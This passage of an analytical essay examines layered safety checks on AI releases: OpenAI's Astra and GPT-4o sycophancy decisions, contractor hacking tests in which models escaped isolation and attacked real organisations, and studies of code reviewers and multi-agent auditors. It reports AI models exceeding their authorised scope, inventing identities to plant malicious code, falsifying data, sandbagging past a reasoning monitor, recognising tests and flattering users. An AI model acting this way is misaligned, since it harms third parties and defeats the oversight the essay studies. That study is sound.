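OpenAI discloses least about the final decision. It says that the Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. It does not say who wrote the report, whether anyone in the group disagreed, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. An executive making the final decision performs a primed check, because she starts from a conclusion that others have already reached. Whether her check is also careless depends on what she asks them, which OpenAI has not described.

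OpenAI was still running a new wave of red-teaming when it declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September. The company says it found further jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and that some of them obtained help with developing cyberattacks. It added defences and was still testing them at launch. A tester who knows that management already considers the safeguards sufficient may doubt that one more finding will matter. However, management may have made its judgement conditional on the remaining results, and OpenAI thinks some jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

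Outside testers at AISI found a problem that one of OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI had given Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits, which Astra never attacked. AISI built a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software projects outside its assignment, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody was harmed. OpenAI published the result and released the model. As far as OpenAI's account shows, AISI could only report the problem.

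Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned against reading much into such low rates, because its time was short and the model often seemed to know it was being tested. Its reviewers evidently did not rely on others to point out the limits of their work.

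The four unnamed organisations found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Either few remained or the testers did not look hard enough. OpenAI could find out which by leaving one known jailbreak unfixed in the test version and seeing how many of the four discover it.

### A fault that every layer could miss

OpenAI tries to make some of the safeguards inside its products fail independently. For example, it trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests and separately trains the classifiers that screen its answers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". The people who approve a release lack this separation because they all rely on tests of the same model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

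Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Awareness therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, although OpenAI could exclude only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

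A model could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the test is no evidence that it would underperform unprompted. If a model did, the advisory group, the executives and the board would all see the same misleadingly low score, and extra care from any of them would not help much. For Astra, the risk is mainly in areas such as biology, where OpenAI rated it lower, because it already had the highest rating for cyberattacks.

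OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company was confident enough to release the model because Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol in its tests. That comparison is sensible, but test results are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested.

### The update that flattered its users

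The GPT-4o update began reaching users on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

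OpenAI published two accounts of the problem a few days apart. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to training that had put too much weight on users' short-term feedback, and did not mention that anyone had noticed a problem before launch. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), disclosed that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Anyone who had read only the first could have concluded that no check had picked up the fault.

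According to the second account, a candidate model normally went through four kinds of review. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff tried the model out, which they called "vibe checks". Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause, and a failure could block the launch. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and studying their reactions. In this case, the automated tests generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched it.

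### Why the doubts did not stop it

Neither account suggests that the testers had slackened. They used the model, and some noticed that something was wrong, although some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style than about flattery. The people who decided to launch more plausibly relied on other checks. They had a warning and set it aside because the other measures looked good. They may have weighed the evidence honestly, without trying to save effort, but a more careful manager might have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong. OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention.

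The warning did reach people with the authority to act on it. OpenAI says it considered withholding the update and decided not to. Under the company's rules, safety tests could block a launch, but a tester's impression of the model's personality could not. OpenAI used even its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It promised to treat problems with personality, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

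The launch process also included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not yet become part of the process.

The A/B tests may even have favored the flattery. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably encouraged the flattery, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on them, so the tests were not an independent check.

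A good A/B test result makes a fault less likely only if faulty updates do well less often than sound ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 36%. If faulty updates do well in A/B tests only a quarter as often as sound ones, a good result lowers that chance to about 12%, and launching might look reasonable. But if the fault is flattery, and flattering models do just as well as sound ones, the chance stays at 36%.

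Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the second account on the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to the managers, arguing that odd models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong with one, so a decision based on impressions feels risky. Which view is right depends partly on how often testers feel uneasy about a sound model, and OpenAI gives no figures for this. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had doubts about one sound update in ten, holding back every update they doubted would cause a needless delay about once every two years. If they had doubts about half of the sound updates, there would be two or three needless delays a year.

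Neither account mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. The people at the top of the process may never have considered the update, much as Boeing's inspectors never checked the door plug because nobody had created the record that would have triggered an inspection.

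### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The GPT-4o testers had only a vague sense that something was off, whereas with GPT-6.1 OpenAI had test results on a problem it already knew about. In July 2026 its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI wrote new tests for models that exceed their assignment, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained why the company had temporarily slowed its work. The GPT-6.1 decision is therefore good evidence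 that OpenAI will stop a release over a measured fault that resembles a recent accident, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to another vague doubt.

It would help to know who made the decision. If a failed test blocked the release automatically, the later reviewers may have had little to do. If executives instead weighed the result against the drawbacks of a delay, they might decide differently next time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, so the rules may also change.

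Acting on more of the existing reviewers' warnings can stop more faults than adding reviewers. Suppose that automated tests catch 60% of serious faults and block the release each time, and that human testers notice half of the rest. If managers act on only one in five of the testers' warnings, the two layers together stop 64% of faults. A second group of testers, equally skilled and ignored equally often, would raise this to about 68%. If managers instead acted on every warning from the first group, the two layers would stop 80%, although managers would also delay more sound models.

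### Whether reviewers slacken

OpenAI's accounts of these releases include no data on whether testers or reviewers take less care because others will check after them. Its testers resemble the first inspectors in the Berlin experiments, who did not detectably relax when they knew a second inspection would follow. The advisory group and the executives are more like the second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's marks, some of whom became less careful. The comparison is loose because an executive reading a report does a very different job from a student searching an image.

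A company could measure this by giving two groups of testers the same model with a known fault, telling one group that its verdict was final and the other that several reviews would follow, and comparing how many in each group reported the fault. For this, OpenAI could use six tasks from one of its tests for Astra. In these tasks, a model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training set-ups that staff had found in real experiments, and people could attempt them too. The withdrawn GPT-4o update would be less useful, since any tester would probably recognise it. Testing the advisory group would be harder, because somebody would have to write a deliberately flawed Safeguards Report and make sure that nobody acted on it.

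### Evaluators and auditors from outside

AI companies promised more layers of checking in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators based permanently in a company should have more time than the three days Apollo had with Astra. But unless the companies also decide who must respond when an evaluator objects, the evaluators could end up like AISI, which found a problem and apparently had no say over the launch.

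On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. OpenAI has had a board safety committee since May 2024, so the auditor would be the bigger change there. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Even if Clayton oversees the accord, that would not mean he decides whether a particular model is ready.

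Some duties already have legal backing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The new framework still builds on the Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group and leadership remain central to the process.

How much an auditor adds depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures might have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4o launch, because the company ran its usual reviews and its rules at the time allowed managers to launch despite the testers' doubts.

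## AI security tests run by an outside contractor in 2026

Some outside testers build and run the tests as well as judge the results, so somebody also has to check that the tests are safe to run. Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests AI models before release to measure how well they can hack. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. To measure everything the model can do, the developers switch off the safeguards that stop its public versions from hacking. The test's isolation from the internet is then the main protection for outsiders. Some of Irregular's 2026 tests had an open internet connection, and in a small number of runs models from all four companies broke into the systems of real organisations.

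### How the companies found out

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a separate test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six had the same target. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations. It had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

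Irregular then told its other clients. OpenAI learned of its case on 29 July and published an account on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026), and Meta disclosed its case later that month. Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular described all four companies' cases as the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July.

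| Company | When the models broke in | How the company found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own search | 30 July (January case: 9 September) |
| OpenAI | Date not given | Irregular told it | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular told it | August |
| Google | May | Irregular says it told the developers | September |

Anthropic at first dated its earliest incidents to April. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found records that its July search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the July search because it wanted to disclose quickly. It then scanned about 481 million records, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as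 serious. Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to correct its own work, which is the opposite of diluted vigilance, although assembling a complete set of records for any other reason might also have revealed the missing ones.

### Who should have checked the isolation

In their accounts of the incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say whose job it was to confirm that the tests were cut off from the internet.

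Anthropic attributes the cause to both a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular, and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular left the connection open on purpose and assumed Anthropic knew, whereas an unknown misconfiguration would mean that both companies believed it was closed. Irregular's postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, supports the second explanation because it describes the access as unintentional. However, it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and it promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with the client.

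Anthropic must have believed the tests were isolated, because it told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. OpenAI's models were told the same thing. Neither company mentions checking whether this was true.

Anthropic lists several checks that might have caught the problem: validating every route to the internet before a test, monitoring the logs as the test ran, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. The simplest check would have been to try opening a public website from inside the test environment. Like comparing the two totals in the Citibank case, this would have required no understanding of the settings.

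Irregular says these tests are hard to monitor. The logs are full of attacks that the test asked for, and the models usually went astray only after hundreds of steps. This explains how a reviewer could overlook an attack on the wrong target, but not how everyone overlooked the connection to the outside world. The test environment is supposed to be sealed, so any outside contact is a fault, whether or not it is an attack. Experts quoted in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* also thought that monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests. There was probably time to act, since Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

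AISI had a similar problem in its own tests that summer and found it much sooner. It had given models internet access for tests that began on 25 July, and some models went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Because AISI had opened the connection deliberately, it had more reason to watch it.

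According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. It does not give the sample size. If it had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6%. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened. Checking the connection beforehand is much more efficient, because one check can reveal a fault that affects every run in the same environment.

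### Irregular's two explanations

Irregular wrote in its postmortem that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the cases its clients disclosed were not materially separate incidents. The postmortem focuses on a test in which the fictional company's name matched a real website. Some models attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

This does not fit Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. Only one of the three involved a matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that several incidents with the same root cause are still several incidents. The matching name also explains only why the models chose that target, which they could reach because the connection was open.

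The fictional name is still useful evidence because it is the only case where Irregular describes a check that someone made. Staff normally search for a fictional name to see whether a real company or website uses it. This time they missed the match, which Irregular attributes to human oversight and to the website being little known. Irregular also plans to repeat the search before each run, since new websites appear all the time. Woodward notes that this would help only if the real website had appeared after Irregular designed the test, and the postmortem does not say whether it had.

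Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave a different emphasis on 3 November. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the "isolation guards" had not been set up as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. This is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI had said. Time pressure is plausible, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which can involve thousands of runs, but it is a weak excuse for omitting a check that might take a few minutes.

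Lahav also said that the fix was straightforward and that Irregular made it on "the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because the break-ins took place over about six months.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, at six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Both figures count only the runs in which a model misused the connection. The connection could have been open in far more runs, and that number would better measure how badly the isolation check had failed.

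### Reliance, a shared supplier or a simple error

All the accounts agree that someone set up the tests incorrectly. But a setup error explains only how the connection came to be open, and we also need to know why it stayed open from January to July. (This assumes that the same mistake was behind all the incidents, as Irregular's statements imply.)

Four rival companies had the same problem because they shared a supplier, Irregular. Constantin argues that the disclosures were mostly about one misconfigured test environment, though people had read them as four companies losing control of four models. This resembles a common-mode failure, but the companies were not checking one another's tests, so Irregular's mistake did not defeat four checks on the same thing. Anthropic would have been just as exposed if it had been Irregular's only client. Sharing a supplier also helped, because Irregular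 could warn OpenAI two days after Anthropic raised the alarm.

Within each test, though, one error may have weakened both the network isolation and the model's own restraint in a common-mode failure. The mistaken belief that the tests were isolated left the connection open and led the companies to tell the models that they were offline. A model that might have held back from attacking a real organisation therefore had reason to think its target was fictional.

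Anthropic relied heavily on this explanation in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind in September after a longer investigation, and now thinks the models tended to dismiss strong evidence that they were on the real internet. Its model Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of another incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. More accurate instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm, but the models' restraint was not a reliable backup for the isolation.

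It is harder to show that the companies were relying on each other. The best evidence is Anthropic's account of the company-wide security effort it began in April. Anthropic says this effort missed its model evaluations, and third-party evaluations "above all". The company therefore seems to have paid less attention to environments that a contractor ran, as we would expect if it was leaving their safety to the contractor.

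However, Anthropic also found mistakes in the isolation of its own internal tests. Models had used some of them, though without compromising outside systems. Anthropic had no contractor to rely on there, so at least some of the neglect had another cause. It may have underestimated the risk. It has since written that it had been largely relying on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, and that it needed a process for verifying that the environment was sealed. If no such process existed, the problem was a missing check rather than a careless one. Each company may still have felt less need to create such a process because the other was involved, which would be diffusion of responsibility between organisations.

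There is even less evidence about whether Irregular relied on its clients. Its postmortem does not suggest that it expected them to verify the isolation. Irregular might have counted on four large AI companies to notice if their models were reaching the internet, but neither Lahav nor the postmortem says so.

People may also have taken less care with one safeguard because they relied on another. An engineer who picks a fictional company name for a sealed environment has little reason to search hard for real companies with that name, because a match should be harmless. Irregular could ask the people who checked the name whether they knew the environment was supposed to be offline, and whether they would have searched longer otherwise.

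The evidence fits a missing check better than a careless one. As with Boeing's door plug, nobody may have had the job of looking. The test plans and the messages between Irregular and its clients would show whether anyone had that job, and what each side thought the other had confirmed. METR may be able to settle this, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it covered the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

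### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions, which it published on 31 August. By default the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must monitor each run and stop it if the model goes beyond its permitted targets. Before the runs, testers should have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another one. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying it has no access, so the instruction still makes sense if the isolation fails.

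The conditions also require the isolation to be verified before every evaluation, but they do not specify who should do it, or even whether Anthropic or the tester is responsible. Anthropic had written in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That should discourage the company from leaving the problem to Irregular, but it does not make any particular employee responsible for checking the connection.

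Anthropic also built monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen, and these reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the records of the incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that its environment was simulated. The model's reasoning in effect primed the check. A monitor that looked only at where the network traffic was going would not have that weakness.

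Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and says that it is greatly expanding the manual review of models' actions. It also set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. The team could help, but only if its members test the isolation themselves instead of just reading a colleague's statement that the environment is sealed. Woodward criticised Irregular's postmortem for giving no dates, no named owners for the improvements and no way for outsiders to verify them.

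OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, including how to agree on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test, but did not name anyone responsible. Meta's security staff reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The article mentions no change in how Meta or Google checks a contractor's set-up.

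Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with the client, which comes closest to assigning the check. The document could record who tried the connection, when, and whether anyone at the client repeated the attempt, but Irregular has not said it will include these details.

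## People who approve the output of AI systems

Companies test an AI model before they release it, but people also check what it produces afterwards, one item at a time. For example, a programmer decides whether to accept AI-written code, or a police officer decides whether software has matched the right face. These reviewers may grow careless because the last 20 items were fine or because somebody else will also check this one, but only the second kind of carelessness is diluted vigilance.

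### Programmers who review AI-written code

AI coding agents write and change software with little human help. On GitHub, where programmers develop and share code, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A human reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or just leave comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers become more lenient as they see more of this code.

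Yu and colleagues studied reviews of pull requests that agents had sent to fairly popular GitHub projects. Of the 2,494 reviewers, they analyzed the 400 who had each done at least ten reviews. These 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months, though the typical person wrote only 17. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. They also divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. Reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

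| Agent | Reviewers | Approval rate in the earlier period | Change in the later period (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only the rise for Copilot is clearly more than chance. The interval for Devin includes zero, although Yu and colleagues describe its rise as clear too. The table doesn't show that Copilot makes people more lenient than other agents do, because Copilot had far more reviewers and the intervals overlap. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, approvals rose by about the same amount for Copilot, Codex and Devin (between 8.7 and 9.8 points). This suggests that the reviewers changed, although all three agents could have improved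 at once.

### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers should approve more code if the code gets better. The agents in the table all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They still think the best explanation is habituation, in which people look less closely after many uneventful reviews.

Yu and colleagues' main evidence is that reviewers wrote less over time. Between the first and last tenths of a person's reviews, the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more of its code but inspect it just as thoroughly.

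Comments are a poor measure of inspection, though, because a careful reader of good code has little to say about it. The correlation may also be partly automatic, because reviewers who move from commenting to approving for any reason will probably write fewer comments. The share of reviews that only commented, without approving the request or asking for changes, fell from about 61% in the first tenth to 52% in the last.

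The other evidence is also ambiguous. The median time between an agent's request and the review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests waited longer while people spent less time reading them, but their data include only the total time. They also conclude that a reviewer's experience explains the rise better than the date does. But each person's later reviews also have later dates, and the typical person wrote 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

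Some simpler explanations for the agents' rising approval rate don't fit the data. The agents' requests did not get smaller, so reviewers were not just approving easier changes. Reviewers also did not become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025 they approved 37.8% of requests from human programmers and 30.7% of those from agents in the same projects. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' rate was about ten points higher. But this comparison can't separate habituation from justified trust, because the agents may have improved while the human programmers did not.

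Habituation is therefore plausible but unproven. If reviewers were approving code without reading it, we might also expect an approval rate much higher than 42%. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how often the approved code later proved faulty. If that rate rose along with approvals, reviewers were probably missing more.

### How to test for dilution in code review

Even clear evidence of habituation would not show that reviewers relied on one another, because a lone reviewer could also get used to an agent's code. Yu and colleagues did not compare requests that had a second reviewer with those that had only one.

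Programmers show some sign of relying on automated checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it had passed its automated tests. This is closer to dilution, since the developers were trusting an earlier check, but we can't infer from it how many faults they miss as a result.

Researchers could plant known faults in copies of real projects and randomly tell reviewers either that their decision is final or that a colleague will review the code after them. Each reviewer should work under both conditions, in random order, so that habituation affects both equally. This would be a better test than comparing projects that require one approval with projects that require two, because projects that require two probably handle riskier code and attract more careful people.

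The test would have to be fairly large. If reviewers find 60% of the faults when their decision is final, researchers would need nearly 400 faulty requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. They would need more if each person reviewed several requests. A test of this size seems feasible, since the 400 people in the GitHub data wrote more than 11,000 reviews in seven months.

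### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act requires a second human check in one case, which is remote biometric identification. This means using software to identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as at a passport gate.

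The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, and a false match can lead them to arrest or turn away the wrong person. The rule's protection may therefore vary by country.

An amending law postponed the start of the requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

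The article does not say that the first person's result must be hidden from the second. The word "separately" suggests that each person has to do their own check, so a joint glance at the screen should not count. But the Act's preamble says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. A log entry shows only that two people pressed a button, much as two signatures on a drug chart show only that two nurses signed. An operator could probably tell a colleague "it's him, can you confirm?" and the log would still show two separate verifications.

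The hospital evidence suggests that this kind of second check adds little, since the checks in Sydney, which were mostly primed, brought no clear benefit. The Berlin letter search is more encouraging, because pairs did well even when the second inspector could see the first one's marks.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would also solve only part of the problem. Both reviewers know that the software has proposed a match, and this knowledge primes them, as the robot's marks primed the students who inspected circuit boards. Mitchell and colleagues note that the Act also expects people who oversee high-risk systems to remain vigilant against automation bias, but Skitka's flight experiment suggests that telling people to verify does little by itself.

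Two careful reviewers may also make the same mistake. The software looks for the most similar face in its database, so its false matches tend to be people who look alike. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9%. If the correlation between their mistakes were 0.5, both would accept about 20%, according to the formula for factory inspectors. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, both would accept 30%.

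An organisation could meet the rule with more independent checks. It could show each reviewer the camera image beside several similar faces from the database, without revealing which one the software chose, and ask which, if any, matches. Each reviewer would record an answer before seeing the other's. The Act permits this but does not require it.

### Telling an AI model that others will check its answer

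AI models now also check the work of other models, which raises the similar question of whether they check less thoroughly if their instructions mention other checkers. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested three models on a search task. The prompt began with a wrong reference number, described as a preliminary guess. To find the right number, the model had to link three facts scattered among irrelevant entries in a computer log. The task came with one of three kinds of background text: software bug reports, questions for AI assistants, or long conversations.

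Some versions of the prompt also described one or more fictional AI auditors that would evaluate the answer and correct any errors. Versions with two or more auditors included a claim that they had all already agreed on the wrong number. Shehata and Li tested each of the three models on 100 texts of each kind with 25 versions of the auditors, which gave 22,500 answers.

| Model and background text | No auditors | One auditor, no opinion stated | Two auditors who agree on the wrong number | Five auditors who agree on it |
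|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, bug reports | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, assistant questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bug reports | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug reports or assistant questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
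| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversations | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

The table gives the share of correct answers. GPT-5.4 did much worse when the prompt included a claim that two auditors agreed on the wrong number, and Gemini did somewhat worse. Claude's accuracy hardly changed, even on the conversations, where it could have fallen a lot.

Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but the large drops look more like priming. The prompt told the model what the others had concluded, much as a nurse might announce a dose before asking a colleague to check it. The version with a single auditor comes closest to testing dilution, since its prompt mentioned a later check without giving the result. In that version, accuracy changed by no more than four points in eight of the nine cases. Shehata and Li accept that the mere presence of an auditor did not cause the large drops.

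GPT-5.4 with the conversations is the exception. When the prompt mentioned a single auditor, its accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, although it adopted the wrong number only 7% of the time and usually just failed to report the right one. The model may have left the work to the auditor, but one case out of nine is weak evidence for a general tendency, and the same model did nearly as well as before with the other two kinds of text.

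With the bug reports and two auditors, the reasoning GPT-5.4 wrote before answering often cited the facts that led to the right number, yet the model gave the right answer only 23% of the time. The equivalent in a cockpit would be a first officer who notices a mistake but doesn't mention it.

Shehata and Li also propose a formula for the decline:

*S* = *S*₀ × e^(−*HL*/*γ*).

Here *S*₀ is the accuracy without auditors, *H* is the difficulty of the task, *γ* is the model's resistance to pressure and *L* is the combined pressure from the auditors. They assumed this shape and did not estimate *H*, *L* and *γ* from the data. The harm did not simply grow with the number of auditors, because accuracy was lowest with two auditors and then partly recovered in five of the six cases for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They point out that the mix of auditors changed along with the number, and the mix mattered.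 Even reversing the order of the same two auditors changed accuracy by up to 24 points.

They conclude that for GPT-5.4 a panel of three or five reviewers lowers accuracy more than the single reviewer it replaces, but this does not follow because their invented reviewers were always wrong. Real reviewers would often agree on the right answer, and a model that followed them would do better. A cleaner test would be to tell a model that one, two or five others will check its answer, without saying what any of them think.

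### Teams of AI agents

Other researchers have studied agents that actually work together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause and for ways to fix it.

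In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that stayed within budget could catch at most half the cases.

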